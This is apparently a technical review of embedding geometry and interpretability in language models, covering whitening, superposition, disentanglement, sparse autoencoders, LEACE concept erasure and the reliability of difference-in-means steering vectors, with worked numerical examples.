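Whitening made every model worse, and the one with the largest average lost the most. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu, 2024) found the same for linear classifiers on eight models and seven datasets, with accuracy falling in 55 of the 56 combinations. Average accuracy fell from 79.5% to 76.3% for BERT and from 81.5% to 66.2% for LLaMA, although whitening raised the IsoScore of Llama 2's embeddings from near 0 to near 1.

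Whitening is invertible when every eigenvalue is above zero, so it can't have removed the class information from these embeddings. A shortage of examples probably explains much of the damage. Whitening stretches the directions with the least variance the most, and a small sample gives the poorest estimates there. In the extreme case, N points that vary in N − 1 dimensions all end up at the same distance from one another, so a classifier trained on some of them can't generalize to the rest.

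LLaMA's embeddings have 4,096 coordinates. Its accuracy fell by 10 to 11 points on the three datasets with more than 10,000 examples, and by 30 points on customer reviews, which has only 3,777. A shortage of examples would produce this pattern if the whitening was specific to each dataset. Accuracy fell by only 5 points on the smallest dataset, but it was already low. Sample size can't explain the losses that Ren and colleagues saw, because they estimated the covariance from 100,000 sentences.

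The results of whitening also depend on how words are weighted. An average over a vocabulary gives a rare word as much weight as "the". *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) weights each word by its frequency instead, and reports better results than ordinary whitening on sentence similarity.

For some tasks, anisotropy even accompanies better separation. Mickus and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, cite a 2023 study by Ait-Saada and Nadif in which highly anisotropic representations gave high-quality clusters. Tight clusters conflict with isotropy whenever a space has many more dimensions than clusters, because K tight clusters can vary along at most K − 1 directions. Mickus and Attieh go further and argue that a cloud of points can never both be isotropic and have well-defined clusters. That claim is too strong, because the four tight clusters that satisfy VICReg's penalties have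 equal variance in both of their dimensions.

In experiments of this kind, they adjusted 384-dimensional sentence embeddings directly to make a linear classifier better at telling positive from negative reviews. As training went on, the two groups became more distinct and IsoScore fell. The correlation between separation and IsoScore was −0.81, and it was between −0.88 and −0.98 in three other tasks. Here, making a concept easier to separate concentrated the embeddings, which is the opposite of what Fraser and Wielopolski's claim would predict.

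Tight clusters are a problem for tasks that rank texts by similarity, however, because they obscure small differences between texts. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) concludes from earlier work that the best degree of isotropy may vary with the task.

### Centring before steering

A shared offset can spoil a steering vector even though it leaves every concept separable. One way to build such a vector is to average the hidden states of texts that show the desired behaviour. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, model each of these states as

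x = αf + b + v,

where f is the direction for the behaviour, α is its strength, b is an offset common to all the model's states and v is noise with an average of zero. The average over many texts tends to αf + b, with α now the average strength. If b is perpendicular to αf and ten times as long, this average has a cosine of only 0.1 with f. Adding it mostly pushes the model along b, which has nothing to do with the behaviour. Subtracting the average state over general text removes b.

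In GPT-2 XL, Jorgensen and colleagues built vectors from fantasy, science fiction and sports stories and listed the top words for each vector. Without centring, the top five words were the same for all three genres, beginning with "unthinkable" and "enormous". With centring, the fantasy list began with "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports list included "victorious". In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they used vectors to trigger six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15, average accuracy was 45.7% with centring and 29.2% without.

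Methods that subtract the average state of contrasting examples cancel b automatically, so they gain less from centring. More recent methods include centring as a step. For example, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) centres hidden states on the average of the class averages, which prevents a class with many examples from shifting the centre towards itself.

Centring helped at some layers of GPT-J but not others. Jorgensen and colleagues had expected it to help most where anisotropy was strongest, but differences in anisotropy between layers did not appear to predict how much it helped.

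## Does a well-spread space keep concepts apart by itself?

A perfectly spread space has no preferred axes. An isotropic Gaussian has density proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/2) at a point z, which depends only on distance from the origin, so rotation leaves the distribution unchanged. The same is true of the uniform distribution on a sphere. Rotation also leaves Fraser and Wielopolski's penalty unchanged, because the penalty depends only on cosines, which rotation preserves.

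A network trained without concept labels can therefore have perfectly spread representations and no coordinate that stands for a single concept. Suppose colour c and shape s are independent standard Gaussians, and the network stores

u = (c + s)/√2 and v = (c − s)/√2.

The two coordinates are again independent standard Gaussians. An object with c = 2 and s = 0 has u = v = 1.41. If someone treats u as the colour coordinate and sets it to 0, the object ends up with c = 1 and s = −1, so half the colour remains and the shape has changed.

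But colour and shape are separable here, because colour lies along the direction (1, 1) and shape along the perpendicular direction (1, −1). Anyone with enough labelled examples can use a probe to find the colour direction and remove it without changing shape. The spread alone doesn't determine which direction is colour, but that is a much smaller problem than if the two concepts couldn't be separated.

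### What the task and the data add

A well-spread space can also be scrambled in worse ways than by a rotation. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero test a map that turns every point of a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud around the origin by an angle of π times the point's distance from it. Each circle of points around the origin only rotates, so the cloud stays exactly Gaussian. But the points (0.5, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), which all start to the right of the vertical axis, end up at (0, 0.5), (−1, 0) and (2, 0). The boundary between positive and negative values of the first factor, the original horizontal coordinate, becomes a spiral that no linear probe can fit.

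LeJEPA's other loss, which matches two views of the same scene, rules this scramble out under certain assumptions. Suppose the scene has N independent factors, each a standard Gaussian with correlation ρ between the two views. A coordinate of the representation that is linear in the factors also has correlation ρ between views, while a purely quadratic one has ρ² and a purely cubic one has ρ³. With ρ = 0.9 these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, so any curvature makes the views match less well. Klindt and colleagues prove that the matching loss of a Gaussian representation is at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and reaches this value only if the representation is a rotation or reflection of the true factors. They also prove that, within their class of worlds, only Gaussian factors give this guarantee.

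The assumption about the data matters in practice. Klindt and colleagues trained an encoder on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When the joint angles were Gaussian samples, a linear function of the angles explained up to 95% of the variance in the representation. When the images came from recordings of the arm carrying out tasks, a linear function explained at most about half. Those recordings violated several assumptions, so the drop can't be attributed to the non-Gaussian angles alone.

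Even where the theorem holds, matching the two views can't determine the rotation, because rotating both together leaves the distance between them unchanged. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot whose learned coordinate mixes the positions of a cup and a knife. If the robot changes this coordinate to slide the cup, the knife may move too.

Zheng and colleagues address this by counting how many observed variables each coordinate affects. Suppose one factor affects only pixel A and another affects pixels A and B, for a total of three dependencies. Two coordinates that each mix both factors would each affect both pixels, for a total of four. Zheng and colleagues prove that the rotation with the fewest dependencies recovers every factor, up to order and sign, if no two factors affect exactly the same set of observed variables and the effects vary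 enough not to cancel. If both factors affected both pixels, the total would be four with or without mixing, so counting dependencies could not separate them.

On encoders trained from images, this method recovered the factors as accurately as a rotation fitted using their true values. Principal component analysis, which uses the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix as axes, left the factors nearly as mixed as before. However, all the images were simulated or rendered, and the method needs an encoder that has already recovered the factors up to a linear map. *SplitJEPA* (2026) addresses a coarser version of the same ambiguity, using varied pairings of observations to separate the factors that stay the same from those that change.

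### Why unlabelled data alone can't settle it

A rounder target than necessary might seem to be the culprit, since a square cloud, for example, does have visible axes. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that the problem is more general. A representation is disentangled, in the usual informal sense, if changing one underlying factor changes only one of its coordinates. Their theorem covers any two or more independent factors z with a probability density. It says that there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which

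- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, and
- every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z, almost everywhere.

One such function works even on a square, where two independent factors are each uniform between 0 and 1. It converts each factor to the standard Gaussian value with the same percentile, rotates the pair by 45 degrees, and converts back. For example, the factors (0.50, 0.84) become the Gaussian values (0, 1), which rotate to (−0.71, 0.71) and convert back to (0.24, 0.76). The new pair is again uniform on the square, but each new value depends on both original factors.

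Two worlds could produce the same images, one from z and the other from f(z). A method that has only the images must return the same representation for both. If that representation is disentangled for one world, it is entangled for the other. The theorem implies that disentanglement can succeed in practice only with assumptions about both the model and the data, as it does in the two results above.

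Locatello and colleagues then tested whether the assumptions built into existing methods were good enough. They compared six methods, all variational autoencoders, which encode an image as a mean vector plus noise and rebuild the image from the noisy vector. Each method added a loss term that encourages the coordinates to be independent. They trained more than 12,000 models, covering the six methods, six strengths of this term, seven image datasets and 50 random seeds.

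Stronger pressure made the coordinates of the noisy vectors less correlated, as intended. But users normally take the mean vector as the representation, and its coordinates generally became more correlated. Only the method that directly penalised the covariance of the means avoided this.

Disentanglement depended heavily on the random seed. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. No one could pick out the good runs without labels, because measures such as reconstruction error did not consistently track disentanglement. Choosing settings by their disentanglement score on one dataset and applying them to another did at least as well as a random choice 59.3% of the time. The scores are also imperfect, and *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled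 Representations* (2020), the longer version of this study, notes that a representation can count as disentangled under one score but not another.

A few labels can help keep concepts apart. *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019) reports that very few labels, even imprecise or incomplete ones, are enough to select a good model from many trained without labels. Using the labels during training worked even better. These results are consistent with Fraser and Wielopolski's approach, which uses sparse and noisy labels to tie chosen concepts to fixed directions.

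A rotation in four dimensions has six free angles. Labeling one concept fixes its direction but leaves three angles free, which rotate the other axes among themselves. That concept can now be located, but the others are as hard to locate as before. Besides labels, Locatello and colleagues suggest grouped examples, the order of events in time, and interaction with the environment as sources of the missing information.

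### More concepts than dimensions

All of this assumes that the space has a dimension for every concept. A language model has thousands of dimensions but may need to represent far more concepts than that, most of them absent from any given text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies superposition, in which a network stores more features (properties of the input, or roughly, concepts) than it has dimensions.

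Their network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h = Wx and then tries to recover the list as

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and b is a learned offset. Column i of W is the direction that stores feature i. Each feature is 0 with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error, with more weight on important features.

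With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how sparse they were. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

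Features stored in a pentagon interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31 and the others −0.81, so when one feature has the value 1, the readings for the other four are 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a negative offset can cancel the positive ones. Interference is harder to handle when two features are active. If both have the value 1 and their directions have a cosine of −0.81, each has a reading of only 0.19. This is rare when features are sparse. At 90% sparsity, two or more of the five features are active in only 8% of inputs, so the network gains more from storing all five than it loses to interference.

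The pentagon shows that superposition can occur without concentration. If the five directions have equal length and the features are independent and equally sparse, the representations average to zero and have the same variance in both dimensions. Their participation ratio is 2, the maximum, and their IsoScore is 1, yet every concept overlaps with all the others. In the earlier embeddings for politeness and French, the points were crowded but the concepts were perpendicular.

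No spreading term can remove this overlap, because there are too few dimensions. For n directions in d dimensions, with n at least d, the average squared cosine between different directions can't be lower than

(n − d) / (d(n − 1)).

For five directions in two dimensions, the bound is 0.375, which the pentagon achieves exactly. The bound is much lower in large spaces. With 100,000 concepts in 4,096 dimensions, a typical cosine can be as small as 0.015. Editing one concept then hardly affects any other single concept, but a hundred other active concepts with random signs could still add noise of about 0.15 to the first concept's reading.

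Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks. The polygons in particular may occur only in the toy model. The basic idea has held up better. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), Olah, Turner and Conerly describe interference between features as a central obstacle to explaining how a whole model works, rather than its behaviour on one example.

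### Does ordinary training fracture concepts?

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that ordinary gradient training often produces something less orderly than superposition, which they call a "fractured entangled representation". A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, such as separate circuits for counting apples and counting bricks. It is entangled if things that should vary independently affect each other.

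Kumar and colleagues compared pairs of small networks that draw the same picture. Each network receives the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, so any neuron's response to all inputs is itself a picture that people can inspect. One network of each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring, with no fixed goal. The researchers rewrote this network with standard layers, then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to copy the picture by gradient descent.

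The two skulls look the same. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and some neurons correspond to the eyes or the mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or close one eye. In the trained copy, the two halves are not symmetric until the output layer, and changing any weight distorts the skull in meaningless ways.

A hidden rotation could explain part of this, since a tidy representation looks messy along the wrong axes. Kumar and colleagues checked for this by redrawing the representations along their principal components, and the result still looked disordered. This check is weak because principal components follow variance, which need not match meaning. Their better check moved all the weights at once in random directions, which doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The evolved skull still changed in sensible ways, but the copy did not.

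It is unclear how far this generalises. The detailed comparisons cover only three pictures, and the evolved networks come from pictures that people chose to keep. Training on one picture of a skull also does little to push a network towards learning symmetry as a general rule. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data, other architectures or extra loss terms might help, and they blame training towards a single fixed objective more than gradient descent itself. Their evidence from large models is thin. In three trials of each, GPT-3 could add up pencils and pens but not chickens and ducks, and GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. Fracture would produce inconsistent answers like these, but so would many other faults.

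Later work supports the contrast between the skulls but weakens the idea that gradient training must end this way. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* replaced the website's visitors with AI agents, and a skull they evolved also changed smoothly under perturbation. But *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026), which compares recurrent networks that infer hidden variables from a series of observations, found that the fully trained network kept the variables apart. The network that became entangled had only its input and output connections trained.

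Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the loss instead of the search. They trained a small autoencoder alongside the main network and rewarded the main network for activations that the autoencoder could compress and rebuild. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular representations. They also tried the method on division modulo 97, a task on which a transformer typically memorises its training examples long before it can solve new ones. With weight decay alone, one run fitted the training data in under 1,000 steps but solved new problems only after about 79,000. Adding the autoencoder cut the number of steps needed to solve new problems by a factor of about 12 in the median case, though each step also requires training the autoencoder.

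The ordinary run also reached that result, and regular patterns emerged gradually in its neurons. So gradient training can make a representation more regular, given enough time and a suitable task. The extra loss rewards compressibility, which is close to the opposite of spread. The fractured skull had far more distinct patterns than the evolved one, whose 24 patterns were enough for the whole picture, so pushing representations apart seems unlikely to fix fracture.

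### Finding concepts after training

Much research on language models starts from a more hopeful assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a simple version, in which a hidden state is the sum of one vector for each concept present. This doesn't require the concepts to be labelled during training. The probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity described earlier support this for particular concepts, since language models are trained to predict text, not to classify it by these properties.

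*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is testable only for one named feature at a time. It also distinguishes between the claim that a probe can read the feature from the representation and the claim that the model uses the feature to produce its output. Both camps could therefore be partly right. For example, if a network had two separate circuits for counting, a probe could still read the count accurately from a direction, and its accuracy would not show that there are two circuits.

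Probes need labels after training, if not during it. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to do without them altogether. A sparse autoencoder approximates each hidden state h as a weighted sum of directions from a large learned dictionary,

h ≈ Σ aᵢdᵢ,

with only a few of the weights aᵢ above zero. Researchers then inspect the texts that activate each direction and give it a name.

Sparsity is the kind of assumption about the data that Locatello and colleagues' theorem requires. If two independent concepts each occur in 10% of texts, coordinates aligned with them are each non-zero 10% of the time. After a 45-degree rotation, each coordinate is non-zero whenever either concept occurs, or 19% of the time, so choosing the sparser description recovers the axes that match the concepts. A spreading term could interfere with this, because if it made the hidden states exactly Gaussian, rotating any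 dictionary would give another that fitted equally well.

It is doubtful whether the method finds the right directions in practice. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov built artificial data with known features. Three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, while explaining about 71% of the variance. On real models, they compared trained autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns they constrained to random values.

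| Test | Trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A good score on such an edit is therefore little evidence that the autoencoder has found a unit the model itself uses. It doesn't show that such units are missing either, because the tests may be too easy to pass.

A second reason for caution is that retraining an autoencoder can produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the space, not a complete list of what the model uses. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), frequent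 features with clear meanings tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a lot.

Some of this instability looks like the rotation problem on a smaller scale. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that features that don't reappear across runs still span subspaces that do, so two runs can recover the same region of the space but divide it along different axes. The unstable features contributed little to reconstruction or prediction, and most responded to rare surface details of the text. For an edit, the important question is whether removing matched features from two runs has the same effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested this on the image encoder DINOv2 and found that the share of matched pairs that passed the test rose between layers 6 and 11.

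## What decides whether editing one direction changes one concept?

Most steering methods start from labelled pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt x followed by an answer that shows the target behaviour, y⁺, and the same prompt followed by an answer that doesn't, y⁻. If a(x, y) is the hidden state at the answer token in some layer, the difference-in-means steering vector for n pairs is

v = (1/n) Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)].

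Steering replaces a hidden state h with h + λv, where v is a concept's vector and λ sets the strength. Projection removal can use the same vector, scaled to length 1, to take the concept out.

### What happens to a second concept

Let u₁ and u₂ be directions of length 1 for two concepts, with a cosine of c between them, and let a hidden state contain an amount a of the first and b of the second, so that h = au₁ + bu₂. The reading for the second concept is h·u₂ = ac + b. Removing the first direction gives

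h − (h·u₁)u₁ = b(u₂ − cu₁),

and the reading for the second concept is now b(1 − c²). The edit has deleted ac, which came from the first concept, but also a share c² of the second concept's own contribution. Steering has a different side effect. Adding one unit of u₁ changes the second reading by c.

| Cosine c | Second concept's own contribution left after removal | Change in its reading per unit of steering |
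|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 0.9 |

Small overlaps therefore matter less for removal than for steering. Some overlap is unavoidable when a space holds many more concepts than dimensions, but if two concepts' directions have a cosine similarity of 0.015, removing one removes only about 0.02% of the other's contribution. Related concepts can overlap far more.

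What remains of the second concept, b(u₂ − cu₁), is still proportional to b. Without noise, a probe trained after the edit could recover b exactly by using larger weights. But the model's later layers keep their old weights, so they receive a weaker signal.

Editing one concept can change another even when their directions are perpendicular, because later layers are nonlinear and can combine what was separate at the edited layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* cites recent evidence that making directions perpendicular is not enough to make behaviours independent.

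The size of an edit matters too. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated hidden states to a fixed cosine with a concept direction, then varied only the states' length. At the strongest setting, states 20% longer than the originals gave lower perplexity than states of the original length, with little change in the effect on the concept. So some of the damage from strong steering is not caused by overlap between concepts.

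### Erasing a concept with the smallest change

Projection removal needs a direction, and a probe's weight vector is not always the right one. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess, a condition they call linear guardedness, if and only if every class has the same average representation. Equal class averages are sufficient because a linear predictor's average output over a class is its output at the class average, and for a convex loss such as cross-entropy, spreading outputs around their average can't reduce the expected loss. When the class averages are equal, giving every example that same average output therefore does at least as well.

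For a concept that is either present or absent, removing the difference Δ between the two class averages is therefore enough. Removing a probe's weight vector w generally leaves some of that difference behind, because w need not point along Δ.

Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the representations least in mean squared distance, among edits that consist of a linear map and a shift. Its formula is

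r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the overall average, W whitens the data, P projects onto the whitened directions that correlate with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. With two classes and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, this simplifies to

r(x) = x − [g·(x − μ) / (g·Δ)] Δ, where g = Σ⁻¹Δ.

Projection removal along Δ and LEACE both subtract a multiple of Δ from each point. The multiple depends on the point's position along Δ in projection removal, and along g in LEACE. The direction g gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot for reasons other than the concept.

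Suppose the two coordinates have variances of 100 and 1 within each class, and Δ = (4, 4). A point lies 10 above the overall average in the first coordinate and at the average in the second. Projection removal subtracts 5 from both coordinates, which is five within-class standard deviations in the second. LEACE subtracts only about 0.1 from both. Both edits make the class averages equal, but projection removal moves this point about fifty times as far.

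The guarantee covers only linear predictors. If examples with the concept lie at −1 and 1 in equal numbers and examples without it lie at 0, the averages are equal, but a nonlinear classifier can tell the groups apart. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that even when the averages are equal, a linear score can be informative if the test is how well it ranks pairs of examples. It also distinguishes erasure over the whole population from erasure within each class of a task. For example, a score might be higher for women than for men among doctors and lower by the same amount among nurses. If the four groups are the same size, the overall averages for women and men are equal, but the score still predicts gender within each profession.

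LEACE keeps the total change small but does not protect any particular second concept. SPLINCE, a later method that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also analyses, additionally preserves the covariance between the representation and a chosen task label. This protects a concept that the user can name and label in advance.

### Steering that pushed the wrong way

Algebra can guarantee equal averages, but not a change in behaviour. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested difference-in-means steering of two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, on 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about personas and behaviours. For each question, they measured the model's preference for the target answer as its score for that answer minus its score for the other one. They varied λ from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the preferences.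 They call the slope steerability, and a negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour.

On several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes. The format of the questions caused part of the problem. The models were easier to steer on some datasets when the target answer was labeled A, and on others when it was labeled B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the training pairs. "Yes" and "No" had similar effects. On many datasets, these factors still left a lot of variation unexplained.

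Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other, so the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of model. Steering vectors usually still worked when the prompt changed, though less well on average. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, which is a problem because people use steering to produce behaviour a model doesn't normally show.

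### Agreement among the training pairs

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for measurements of the training pairs that would predict whether steering would work. He steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards 36 behaviours, normally building each vector from 250 questions and testing it on 500 others.

One measurement was agreement, the average cosine between the steering vector and the individual differences that make it up. The other was the separation of the two groups along the steering vector,

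d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2),

where m₊ and m₋ are the groups' average positions along the vector and s₊² and s₋² are their variances. Behaviours with high agreement and high separation responded more strongly and more reliably to steering.

Separation along the steering vector is a stricter requirement than linear separability. In the two-dimensional example above, with Gaussian noise, the best flat boundary misclassifies about 2% of examples. Along the steering vector, which is the difference between the class averages, d′ is only 0.8, and a boundary perpendicular to it misclassifies about 35%. A probe can therefore detect a concept easily even when the two groups overlap heavily along the steering vector.

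Changing the wording of the training prompts didn't fix the unreliable cases. Braun's seven types of prompt produced vectors with different directions but similar performance. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues found in a related paper, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), that 29% to 43% of test questions moved the wrong way, depending on the type of prompt, and about half did for the six least steerable datasets. Braun concludes that a single straight direction is too simple to represent many behaviours.

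### Signal and noise in newer models

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended this work to six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Of their 38 datasets, 26 were on personas, five on truthfulness and seven on safety. They used half of each dataset to build the steering vector and measure separation, and the other half to measure steerability.

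Their main measure is a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖v‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻),

where Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ are the covariance matrices of the two groups of hidden states. The trace Tr adds up the variance in all coordinates. Across datasets, layers and models, the pooled correlation between this ratio and steerability was 0.76.

Bhattarai and Alhanai compared it with agreement and two other measures, manifold capacity and intrinsic dimension. Manifold capacity is higher when the two groups stay separable after random projection to fewer dimensions. They estimated intrinsic dimension from the individual difference vectors. The table gives correlations with steerability, first as a range over the six models and then for all models together after removing the average effect of each dataset or each layer.

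| Measure | Six models | Dataset effects removed | Layer effects removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Intrinsic dimension was the weakest predictor throughout. In all six models, higher intrinsic dimension was associated with lower steerability on the persona datasets but higher steerability on the truthfulness and safety datasets.

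If the noise in the two members of a pair is independent, agreement (the average cosine between a single difference and the steering vector) is roughly √(SNR/(1 + SNR)), where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. An SNR of 0.1 gives an agreement of 0.30, and an SNR of 1 gives 0.71.

Part of the correlation with steerability may be an artifact of vector length. The experiments add λv without normalizing v, so a longer v makes a larger edit at the same λ, and the squared length of v is also the numerator of the ratio. But length can't be the whole explanation, because agreement doesn't depend on the overall scale of the differences and predicts steerability almost as well. On the persona datasets, the full ratio also generally predicted steerability better than its numerator or denominator alone, with one model as the exception.

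### Why separation might help

To find out what the ratio detects, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial hidden states with a known concept direction v₀. Each state was a sum of v₀ and 20 to 120 other active features, drawn from a dictionary with up to 100 times as many features as dimensions. The positive and negative examples differed only in the average strength of v₀. Over 6,000 runs, the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with recovery, the cosine between the steering vector and v₀. Its correlation with the number of active features was −0.33, and with the largest overlap between features it was −0.01.

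A short calculation accounts for most of this. The other features are equally common in both groups, so they cancel in the difference of averages except for sampling error, whether or not they overlap. If the true signal-to-noise ratio is S and there are n pairs, recovery is about

√(nS / (1 + nS)).

With S = 0.01, 25 pairs give a recovery of 0.45 and 400 pairs give 0.89. The way the artificial data was constructed therefore nearly guarantees the strong correlation. The correlation supports a plausible explanation for the results in real models, that steering works when the examples are clear enough to reveal the right direction, but doesn't test it in those models.

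Even if overlap doesn't affect how well a method finds a direction, it could still affect what else an edit changes. The largest overlap in the artificial data was set at a cosine of about 0.24, so one unit of steering along v₀ would change the reading of the most similar feature by about 0.24, however accurately the method had recovered v₀. The experiment did not measure these side effects.

### Separation is not the same as spread

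The signal-to-noise ratio compares the gap between two groups with the variation around their averages. Like linear separability, it doesn't change when all the embeddings are shifted by the same offset or scaled by the same factor, so it leaves out much of what people mean by concentration.

Spreading representations over more dimensions can lower the ratio of the squared distance between two groups' averages to the sum of their total variances. Suppose the averages are 4 apart, and each group has a variance of 1 in each of eight directions. The ratio is 16/(8 + 8) = 1. If each group instead has a variance of 1 in each of 80 directions, the representations have a much higher effective rank, but the ratio falls to 0.1. Spreading raises the ratio only if it widens the gap for the concept enough to outweigh the unrelated variation it adds.

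These results give some support to Fraser and Wielopolski's third claim, that inseparable concepts are hard to edit, if "inseparable" means poorly separated relative to the noise. They don't support the broader idea that concentrated representations are hard to edit, because Bhattarai and Alhanai did not compare steerability with average cosine or effective rank. Their closest measure of overall shape was intrinsic dimension, which described the differences between pairs, not the full set of hidden states.

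The evidence is also correlational, as Bhattarai and Alhanai point out. A third factor could make a concept both well separated and easy to steer. A stronger test would change a concept's separation while holding other things fixed, then measure steering again. Bhattarai and Alhanai also scored only multiple-choice answers, so a vector could count as successful even if it made the model's ordinary writing worse.

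### Different vectors with similar effects

A vector that steers well need not be the direction that the model itself uses for the concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue this from a linear approximation. For small edits, adding λv to a hidden state changes the output scores by about λJv, where J is the matrix of slopes of the scores with respect to the hidden state. If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

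J(v + v₀) = Jv,

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. If the output depends only on the first of two coordinates, for example, (1, 0) and (1, 5) steer identically, although they are 79 degrees apart. Behaviour alone can't identify which of them represents the concept. The proof holds only to first order, and since J varies with the prompt, the model must ignore the same v₀ on every prompt.

To test the idea, Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct towards five traits, including formality and politeness. Adding a random perpendicular vector to v changed the trait scores on average by 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, which is negligible by a common convention. They also compared the difference-in-means vector with the main direction of variation in the same hidden states. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their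 trait scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. This comparison is hard to interpret, because two vectors that barely affected a trait would also give similar scores.

Adding a random vector perpendicular to the steering vector v clearly affects the model's output. In Qwen, adding one as long as v moved the next-token scores 85% to 105% as far as steering itself had. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this had less effect than replacing v with a random vector of the same length, but geometry alone would produce such a difference. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times that length apart, so replacing v is a larger change than adding to it, and adding should have about 0.71 times the effect of replacing. In Qwen the ratio was 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's ratios of 0.47 to 0.68 are better evidence that the model is less sensitive to some directions.

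The experiments best support the narrower conclusion that vectors with similar effects on one measured trait can change the output in different ways. So success on the target trait is weak evidence that an edit changed only that trait.

### Concepts that only seemed unsteerable

A failed edit can be just as misleading as a successful one. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) studied 512 concepts in five groups: fears, moods, personas, areas of expertise and love of particular places. For each concept, they gave the model 400 general statements, half of them preceded by an instruction, such as to speak as someone afraid of marriage. They then used a learning method to look for a direction that distinguished the hidden states with the instruction from those without it.

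Every prompt ended with the same four formatting tokens, and steering success depended heavily on which token's hidden states were used. In Llama 3.1 8B, hidden states from the first token led to successful steering for 74.5% of the fears, compared with 9.3% to 12.1% for the other three. For moods, the third token did better than the first, at 99.0% versus 72.5%. A researcher who used only the third token would have concluded that most fears can't be steered in this model.

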